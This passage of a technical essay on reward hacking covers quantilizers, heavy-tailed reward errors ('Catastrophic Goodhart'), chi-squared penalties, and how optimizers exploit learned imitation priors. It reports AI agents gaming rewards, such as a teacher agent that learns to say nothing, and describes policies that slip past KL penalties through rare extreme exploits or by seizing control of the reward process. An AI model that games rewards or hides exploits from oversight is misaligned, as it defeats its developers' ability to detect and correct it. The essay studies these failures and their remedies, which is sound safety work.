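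The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. A small *q* leaves few demonstrations to learn from (the top tenth of the 380 pinball games is 38), which may partly explain the disappointing result. So the experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad objective, but give only mixed evidence that it works better than imitation.

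### Dangerous plans that people might try

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its prior to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. The objection has some merit, because a quantilizer preserves the prior's odds among actions entirely above its cutoff, so it cannot make excellent actions more common relative to disasters that rank equally high. In the medical example, the excellent reply is 99 times as common as the dangerous one under both the prior and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. With *q* = 0.031, the cutoff removes part of the excellent reply's probability, so it is only about 30 times as common. Quantilizing still helps by replacing mediocre replies with both excellent and dangerous ones, which is a good trade if disasters are rare enough. The tilted distribution at β = 1 does worse on the same measure, making the dangerous reply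 four times as common as the excellent one.

Taylor and colleagues consider the choice of prior the main difficulty. A random action from the top 1 percent has to be likely to solve the task, and a random action from the whole prior has to be safe. One critic of the face analogy doubted that random actions from a model of human behavior would be safe. A person could try to build an expected utility maximizer, so the model gives that action some probability. The action would also score very well, since a maximizer would be excellent at achieving the objective.

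MIRI's summary had already addressed a version of this, saying that a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its prior. Under the guarantee, if the prior gives such plans a total probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses one at most once in ten million decisions. If the prior gives them 1 percent, the quantilizer might choose nothing else. Only the probability of plans likely to work matters, because an agent that predicts outcomes well would rank hopeless attempts low. Many people might try to build a powerful maximizer, but very few would write down a plan that succeeded. Successful plans would be more probable under a prior learned from AI engineers than under one learned from nurses, and they would presumably become more probable as powerful maximizers became easier to build.

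The risk also grows with the number of decisions. At one chance in a million per decision, an agent that simply imitated people would have about a 1 percent chance of choosing such a plan at least once in 10,000 decisions. In the quantilizer's worst case, one chance in ten thousand per decision, that rises to about 63 percent.

The objection is more serious for a KL penalty. Once a plan is in the top fraction, a quantilizer does not make it any more likely for having an extraordinary score. Optimization with a KL penalty does, and building a maximizer is the sort of plan to which a proxy reward might give such a score. Within a KL limit of 4.6 nats, the probability of choosing that plan could rise from one in a million to 38 percent in a single decision.

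## Can a policy stay close to its prior and still go wrong?

A policy can stay close to its prior and still go wrong if the reward model's errors are extreme enough. It can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet have no more true value than that policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which is also their name for the phenomenon. In the earlier examples, disaster became likely only with a budget of several nats. Here a thousandth of a nat can be enough, because the policy copies its reference almost all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous proxy score.

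### Heavy and light tails

The result depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Let *F̄*(*t*) be the probability that a reply from the reference policy has a reward above *t*. The rewards are heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a>0,$$

which means that *F̄*(*t*) eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise they are light-tailed.

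Human heights have light tails, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, whereas financial returns have heavy tails. An exponential distribution with mean 1, which is light-tailed, exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and essentially never exceeds 100. A power law with *F̄*(*t*) = 1/*t*³ exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 100 once in a million. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is huge, not because both are fairly large.

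### A large gain for almost no divergence

Suppose rewards average zero under the reference policy. For a number *c* and a threshold *t* far above it, we can construct a new policy by raising the total probability of rewards above *t* to *c*/*t* and scaling down all other probabilities to compensate. A share *c*/*t* of outcomes then has a reward above *t*, so the average reward rises by at least about *c*.

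The KL divergence is easy to compute, because the construction uses only two probability ratios, one above the threshold and one below:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)} \;+\; \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

As *t* grows, the first term goes to zero because its numerator and denominator both approach 1. The second term is smaller than (*c*/*t*) ln(1/*F̄*(*t*)). With heavy tails, ln(1/*F̄*(*t*)) grows more slowly than any multiple of *t*, so the second term also goes to zero. With an exponential tail, ln(1/*F̄*(*t*)) equals *t*, and the KL divergence approaches *c* nats.

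Here are the costs for *c* = 10, using the power law and the exponential distribution from above:

| Threshold *t* | New probability above *t* | KL, power law (nats) | KL, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

The average reward rises by 10 in every exponential case and by about 15 in every power-law case (where outcomes above *t* average 1.5*t*). Other policies can gain 10 under the exponential distribution with less divergence, but they still need at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with light tails, a small divergence permits only a small change in the average.

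The construction also works for language models. It multiplies the probability of every reply with reward above *t* by one factor and that of every other reply by another. Because a language model writes by appending tokens, with no outside chance involved, some policy produces exactly these probabilities, and its divergence from the reference is the one in the table. If rewards were heavy-tailed and had no maximum, the sum *Z* in the tilted distribution would be infinite at every β, and there would be no best policy. But a model with a finite context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count rewards as heavy-tailed if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to sufficiently large values.

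Suppose true value is light-tailed and only the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. As the policy's divergence from the reference goes to zero, its true value must return to that of the reference, while its proxy reward can be enormous. "Catastrophic" therefore refers to the optimization's failure to improve true value, not to any harm it causes.

If true value has a heavy tail on the negative side, a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy does not limit the expected harm. A policy that departs from its reference once in 100,000 replies, and does 10 million units of harm when it does, causes an average of 100 units of harm per reply. A developer who sampled 10,000 of its replies would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual. So a very bad policy can have a low KL divergence, even though the divergence a policy has actually reached seemed the best measure of optimization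 pressure.

### When the error does no harm

The same paper contains an encouraging theorem about a proxy reward *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. If *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

The tilted distribution shows why. Its multiplier splits into two factors:

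$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\; e^{X/\beta}.$$

Since *X* is independent of *V*, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true value, which shifts just as it would under a perfect reward model. If *V* and *X* are normally distributed and *V* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected true value is 1/β, so it is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1, however large the errors are. The errors only increase the policy's divergence from its reference, which at β = 0.1 is 50 nats with no error and 100 nats if *X* also has standard deviation 1.

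Independence is the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models probably violate it. Milder-sounding conditions don't work. In their counterexample, *V* is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with variance 4 when *V* lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have light tails. Yet a very high proxy reward nearly always comes from a large error on a fairly ordinary reply, so the expected true value stops improving. (They give its limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, but the point stands.)

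### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama results matter more because nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy.

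Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for it. Their program started from a text and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise Starling's score. If a policy uses some text a small fraction α of the time and otherwise copies the reference, which gives that text probability *q*, its divergence is approximately α ln(α/*q*). The best text they found scored about 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for the chat model, and had a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it 1 percent of the time would cost

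$$0.01\times(\ln 0.01 + 1340) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

for a gain in average reward of only 0.026. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could confine itself to the best one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary replies. Against this reward model, the exotic text is a terrible bargain.

Light-tailed independent errors would not explain why true value fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent, because replies that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad. A better search might also find heavy tails in open reward models, or the models Gao's team used might have had them. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, so no search can settle the question by checking every one.

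The earlier post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argues that heavy tails are much more likely when the reward comes from open-ended real-world results. This seems right, because an estimate of a business plan's profits could be wrong by a factor of a million, while an error that large is much less plausible in a score for how well a paragraph reads.

### Would training find such a policy?

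The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training produces them. They are only one family of high-scoring policies, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, which might allow true value to grow too.

They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a fixed target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. With the divergence fixed, it can make the exploits more extreme by making them rarer or by lowering the quality of its ordinary replies. Once the average reward is large, the loss of quality matters less. This is a toy model, not a proof, but in it the policy stays within the divergence limit while its true value returns to the starting level.

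A commenter on the post objected that training can only reinforce replies it has sampled, so if a few replies had rewards large enough to change the whole policy, they would be trivial to catch as outliers. The authors accepted this as fair and now say the bad policy might be "difficult" to recognize, rather than "impossible". They remain concerned about future systems that pursue reward skilfully in situations they never met in training, or whose training people cannot inspect. For present chatbots, the objection seems to me strong enough that logging the highest rewards is an easy and sensible precaution.

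### The ceiling in classifier guidance

Classifier guidance cannot fail in this way, because the theorem requires rewards that can exceed any threshold. The objective in classifier guidance is ln *p*(*c*|*x*), the logarithm of a probability, which never exceeds zero. If unguided images have an average log-probability of −6.9 for the label, no image can beat that average by more than 6.9. A generator that produced such an image once in 100,000 samples would raise its average by only about 0.00007.

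Other objectives lack this ceiling. Activation maximization often maximizes a unit's raw activation, which can rise far above any value that photographs produce. Classifier-free guidance is an intermediate case. With exact models, its ratio *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*) cannot exceed 1/*p*(*c*), but the ratio estimated by two learned networks can.

Guidance may therefore have a fairly clean record partly because its objective is bounded, as well as because of the prior. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental finding. One could test it by guiding the same diffusion model first with a classifier's log-probability and then with its raw score for the label. If the inference is correct, it weakens the third step of the hopeful argument, which credits the prior alone with keeping images away from outputs that the objective badly overrates. An agent with a prior but an open-ended objective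 would then lack the protection that the bound provides.

A ceiling on the reward rules out only this one failure. The four medical replies had a maximum reward of 8, and the dangerous one still reached a probability of 58 percent at β = 1.

### Bounded rewards

The obvious remedy is to cap the reward for language models too. Wang and colleagues' reward, the log-probability of beating a reference answer, already cannot exceed zero. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the probability itself, averaged over several reference answers, so its reward always lies between 0 and 1.

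The ceiling on reward has to apply to each reply. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the *average* reward makes matters worse. Once the average is high, the policy has little more reward to gain, so it does best by reducing its divergence from the reference towards zero, which returns true value to the reference level.

Bounding a reward can also misrepresent what people want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true objective, profit, is heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping does little harm in Atari games, where researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. Human values look more like the trading case, since some harms are vastly worse than others.

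### Penalties on large probability ratios

The other remedy changes the penalty. In the power-law table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats, but the χ² divergence, which squares probability ratios, rises from about 10,000 to 100 million. However a policy goes about it, raising the average reward by 15 under that power law requires a χ² divergence of at least 300. (This protection needs rewards with a finite variance, which very heavy tails do not have.)

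Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence. At order 2, which corresponds to χ², it is

$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\,\max\{r(x)-t,\;0\}.$$

The policy never gives replies with rewards below some threshold *t*, and above it the multiplier grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With a threshold of 0, the multipliers for the four medical replies are 0, 1, 2 and 8. The policy then gives the dangerous reply 1.6 percent of the time, and its average true value is about 1.2. A tilted policy at the same KL divergence, about 0.98 nats, has multipliers of 1, 2.1, 4.5 and 403. It gives the dangerous reply 19 percent of the time, and its average true value is about −1.2.

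There is also a statistical reason to prefer χ². Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on replies from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on another policy's replies satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,|\text{error}|\right] \le \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

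So χ² measures how far accuracy on familiar replies carries over to new ones. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this fact. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, a KL penalty can multiply a reply's probability by as much as *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The paper's penalty, which combines χ² with KL, limits the factor to roughly 11.

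One experiment compared the χ² method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has an implicit KL penalty, on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. With a weak penalty weight of 0.005, the χ² method won 50.6, 52.8 and 51.6 percent of comparisons with a baseline after one, two and four passes through the data, while DPO won 14.7, 3.4 and 0.5 percent. At DPO's usual settings, a weight of 0.05 and one pass, the results were nearly equal, at 56.5 and 55.8 percent. The same weight is a stronger restraint in the χ² method, so the method's main advantage is that a badly chosen weight does less damage, while the best achievable result hardly changes.

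Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned χ² into a guarantee about true reward. Suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. Let Δ*U* and Δ*V* be the changes in average proxy and true reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under the reference. Then

$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

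With ρ = 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of about 0.38, but a proxy gain below 1.2 does not guarantee any true gain. The theorem does not assume independence, and it holds even if the proxy is wildly wrong on replies that the reference policy almost never gives. It also implies a penalty strength proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes as its starting point. Developers would have to estimate ρ, which they can do by having people judge ordinary behaviour.

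In the chatbot experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. KL does nearly as well as χ² when β is well chosen and the reward model is ordinary.

The difference should be larger with heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of replies but makes high scores enormous. This change would not affect best-of-*n* sampling, which uses only the ranking. As the policy moved away from its reference, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. All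 the runs used a penalty weight of 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the higher orders also restrained the policy more. Some of the improvement may come from this stronger restraint alone.

In another test, the extreme rewards were not built in. Instead, a policy was trained to attack a reward model by feeding it raw token numbers, which can form nonsense that the model scores highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the separate model's score levelled off. The set-up is artificial because the attacked model did not receive the prompt, but the result suggests that a reward model with light tails on ordinary text can develop heavier ones once a policy is trained to exploit its flaws.

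Even a strict cap on probability ratios, like the quantilizer's, can fail if it is set too high. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, then as the reward threshold for selecting replies rises, the average true value of the selected replies eventually returns to the reference average. Suppose that true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model scores replies perfectly except for one in 10,000, chosen at random, which it overrates enormously. The top 1 percent of replies by reward have an average true value of about 2.6, because only one in a hundred is an error. But the top 0.01 percent are all errors, so their average true value is zero, the same as the reference average.

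## Can a learned imitation of people be trusted as the prior?

A learned imitation of people restrains an optimizer less than the people themselves would. The imitation assigns a little probability to things they would never do, and an optimizer can find and do those things while keeping a KL divergence from the imitation that hardly grows with the amount of training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved this for an idealized imitator and found signs of the same weakness in a real language model. Total reward in the proof lies between 0 and 1, so the result doesn't depend on heavy-tailed reward errors, and capping the reward would not help.

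### Two divergences in opposite directions

An imitator learns by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded human actions. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the person's policy to the imitator's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of the RLHF penalty, which measures the divergence in the other direction, from the policy being trained to the reference.

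Let τ be the policy of the trusted people, π₀ the imitator's policy, and π the policy produced by training on reward. Imitation learning makes the KL divergence *D*(τ‖π₀) small, and the penalty keeps *D*(π‖π₀) small. Developers want *D*(π‖τ) to be small too, but it can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, and the imitation lands heads once in 200 tosses. The divergence from the trusted coin to the imitation is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation appears very accurate. If a new policy copies the imitation exactly, the divergence from the policy to the imitation is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the trusted coin is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does.

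More data reduces the leftover probability only slowly. Suppose an imitator has seen a million human actions, none of which was a certain harmful one, and still gives that action a probability of one in a million. Compared with ruling the action out, this lowers the log-probability of the whole record by only about 1 nat, so training corrects it only weakly. A policy that always takes the harmful action then has a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, from the imitator. With a billion observations and a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7 nats. Karras and colleagues argued that diffusion models produce some broken images because their training has the same asymmetry.

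### Switching after an unprecedented event

That calculation assumes that the million observations are relevant to the current situation. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns situations the imitator has never seen.

Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. It gives every computer program that could be generating the human actions an initial weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

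The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts people well. Write a longer version that makes the same predictions until some event *E* happens, and from then on predicts that people will follow a plan with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The longer version doesn't need to store the plan. It only needs a description of *E*, a description of the reward, and code that searches for a good plan. Let Δ be the number of extra bits. The longer version then starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
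3. As long as *E* has never happened, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of human data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. When *E* happens for the first time, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to people suddenly switching to the plan.

If π\* is the policy that follows the plan, every sequence of actions *a* after the event satisfies

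$$\pi_0(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \Delta \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}.$$

(The theorem as printed has a looser bound of about 1.44Δ nats, but the proof gives this one.) The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, however long that is. The agent incurs the KL penalty for switching behavior only once, because the imitator then predicts that it will continue the new behavior.

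The extra length has four parts:

$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

*U* is the utility function, which is very short if it only adds up rewards. The constant *d* covers the code for searching and for Bayes' rule. In the third part, *v* is the value the plan has to reach and ξ is the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far. The program needs their product to determine when its search can stop. This part can grow only roughly as fast as the logarithm of the history's length, since *v* can be chosen to make the product a round number.

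More training data increases the KL divergence needed for the switch, mainly because fewer simple events are left that have never happened before, which raises *K*(*E*). This rise is extraordinarily slow, because the arrival of a particular time step is itself an event, and "step one trillion" takes hardly more bits to describe than "step one million". Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent with a KL budget can also copy the imitator until such an event occurs, using none of the budget, and then use all of it at once.

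The theorem shows that a high-reward policy has only a small KL penalty. To conclude that such a policy would be harmful, Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward requires something people would never do, such as seizing control of the process that sets the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find this out.

How much KL divergence the switch adds depends on Δ, for which the paper gives no number. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats. If the extra code filled a page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, it would add about 11,000 nats, far above any budget discussed so far. A KL penalty could still allow the switch, because it only subtracts from the agent's reward. At β = 0.1, the agent would lose about 1,100 units of reward once, and if the switch earned it an extra 0.5 per action, it would be ahead after about 2,200 actions. Training usually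 treats each chatbot conversation separately, so the penalty would apply again in each one. This gives chatbots some protection that an agent with one long life would lack.

Replacing KL with total variation distance would make things worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on it, only reward-maximizing actions become more probable, even if the prior is the trusted policy itself.

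A quantilizer would be less likely to make the switch if it chose a whole plan at once. With *q* = 0.01, it could raise a one in 10³⁰ probability of the switch to at most one in 10²⁸. If it chose one action at a time, 15 decisions could be enough to make the switch likely.

### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which had not been trained on reward, wrote the student's lines and also served as the prior for the teacher's lines. A small network scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

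The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent that strategy kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy network that cannot exceed a total KL budget for the conversation and that sets how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. They raised the budget gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

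With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. Mixtral then usually had the student say nothing either, and the scoring network gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. A delighted reply could have scored up to 1, but empty exchanges use so few tokens that many more of them fit into a conversation. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for still more. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little to the KL divergence, because Mixtral assigned high probability to more empty turns after seeing the earlier ones. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy but could not keep it up reliably.

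GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, so a smaller divergence per token did not mean more normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total divergence. Over 256 tokens, 20 nats averages only 0.08 per token, which would look harmless in a training log.

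Their explanation is that Mixtral is more likely to stay silent than real teachers are. A policy that always does something the prior does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of about 10 nats from it, and they find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering lines like "I didn't want to bother you" with nothing. This is a guess, since nobody counted. Mixtral presumably learned from many kinds of text besides transcripts of teachers, and these may well include blank worksheets and broken dialogues with consecutive empty turns. In that case, the model may have imitated its data accurately, and the mistake was to treat the data as a record of trustworthy teachers, though the result is equally bad for a developer who relies on the penalty.

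The experiment supports the part of the argument that says simple behaviour incurs little KL penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test the claim that reward-maximizing plans incur little penalty because they are simple to describe. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

### How close are networks to the ideal predictor?

Researchers disagree about how closely language models resemble Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior, and proves that its computable version never gives a text more probability than the original does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. The first paper's upper limit would not settle the matter for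 KL penalties, because the theorem needs a lower limit on the probability that the imitator gives the switch.

Real networks could well fall below that limit. The ideal predictor can give a clever plan a decent probability because one of its programs computes the plan. A network that cannot compute the plan has to give its steps low probabilities. If each of 1,000 steps had a probability of one in ten, following the plan would add about 2,300 nats of KL divergence. Patterns like silence add little with today's models because they are easy to continue, while a long and ingenious plan probably adds much more. Unfortunately, this protection depends on the imitator predicting poorly. A better predictor would need fewer steps to detect a skilled planner, and would then give each further step a higher probability.

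Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the same researchers, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator is probably safe when nothing optimizes against it. They point out that no human has ever taken total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating people very poorly. One argument they reject comes from David Krueger, who suggests in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity would imitate human decisions by learning to plan. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the model might then plan optimally instead of as a person would. They reply that a model that behaves like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

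The two papers are compatible, even though the theorem's proof uses such a cumbersome model, because cumbersome models get little weight but not zero. With 100 extra bits, an imitator running on its own might make the switch once in 10³⁰ opportunities, which is negligible. But an optimizer allowed 69 nats of KL divergence from the imitator can make it every time. An imitator that is safe to run on its own can therefore be unsafe as the only restraint on an optimizer.

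### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that *under*estimates the probability of every action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of models of the person, including each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all likelier ones. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

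Suppose the set contains two models. The first gives three possible actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator takes the first action 60 percent of the time, takes the second 30 percent of the time, and asks for help the remaining 10 percent. It never takes the third action, because the first model assigns zero probability to the person taking it.

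If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator π_α can never give an action more probability than the person would. This removes the problem with the direction of KL divergence:

$$\pi_\alpha(a) \le \tau(a) \;\text{ for every } a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the person and cannot do anything the person would never do. A program that predicts a switch to a reward-maximizing plan can only lower the probability of other actions. After an unprecedented event, the most plausible models are likely to make different predictions, so the agent has to ask for help.

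Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented job, choosing the kind of restaurant to recommend to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations are clearly wrong. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee it was replacing. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

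They also proved that requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. The upper bound on that sum is enormous, about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in the restaurant example, so the reassurance comes from the simulation rather than the theorem.

The method is not yet practical, mainly because nobody knows how to approximate it well for anything like a language model. One could train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data could easily miss the same possibilities.

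The guarantee also requires that the imitator start with the true model of the person among those it considers, which is unrealistic for human beings. And α has to be well below that model's initial weight, which the designers don't know. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model, and if it is too small, the imitator will ask for help constantly.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that runs on existing models. A program draws an output from one of several models and checks the probability that the others assign to it. The program is likely to accept an output that enough of the models could have produced, and if it accepts nothing after *R* attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most *R* times the average chance under the safest models, and nobody needs to know which models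 those are. However, even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, and the program would then nearly always refuse. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method. If every model were a Bayesian imitator of the same people, the method would also not remove the switch in Cohen's theorem, because all of the models would assign the switch some probability.

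*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model cautious, training it to give low scores where it might be wrong. With an ordinary reward model, policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but with the pessimistic model they did better without it. This approach would avoid relying on an imitator, but unprecedented events would then be a problem for the reward model, which also has to detect when its scores are unreliable.

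In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggested checking behaviour at several scales. Each blank line from the silent teacher is unremarkable once the pattern has begun, but a summary of the conversation would probably look strange, so a penalty on improbable summaries might catch the behaviour. The reader noted that this would need testing.

### Imperfect priors in image generation

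Image priors have the same flaw. The LessWrong reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images made to fool a classifier. Yet people use image generators every day without trouble, because they usually notice a bad picture at once and make another.

Anyone who read the silent teacher's transcripts would have noticed the problem just as quickly. The policy in the theorem is harder to catch because it copies the imitator until something unprecedented happens, so every test before then shows normal human behaviour. An image generator cannot wait in this way because it starts each picture afresh.

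Looking at the output is not a complete safeguard for pictures either. Kalai and colleagues had an image generator make pictures for 30 prompts, such as a horse running through a meadow, and hid a made-up credit card number in some of them. The marked pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from every one. When one of three sources produced marked pictures, choosing a source at random would have returned a marked picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, although at its strictest setting it gave no picture for 11 of the 30 prompts. This was an easy test because the source of the marked pictures gave each of them a probability of 1, so any method that compares probabilities could easily detect them.

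## What changes when the sample is a plan carried out in the world?

People can judge a picture by looking at it, but they judge an action mostly by what happens afterwards. A learned prior therefore protects an agent less well than it protects an image generator, for several separate reasons. Some of these have good technical remedies. The most stubborn is that people recognize faces almost perfectly and good futures poorly, so a plan can be quite ordinary, win their approval and still be bad. (Two other differences have come up already: a classifier's log-probability has a ceiling, and an image generator cannot behave normally until something unprecedented happens.)

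### Ordinary actions can have extraordinary results

An image prior assigns a probability to the image itself, which is also what people judge. The usual KL penalty on an agent compares only the probabilities of its actions, and a disaster can consist entirely of probable actions. For example, giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin is ordinary, but doing it at every dose can be dangerous. The third step of the hopeful argument assumes that a prior protects an agent for the same reason it protects a picture, but that reason does not apply here.

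Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on the situations an agent gets into. They describe those situations by the occupancy measure,

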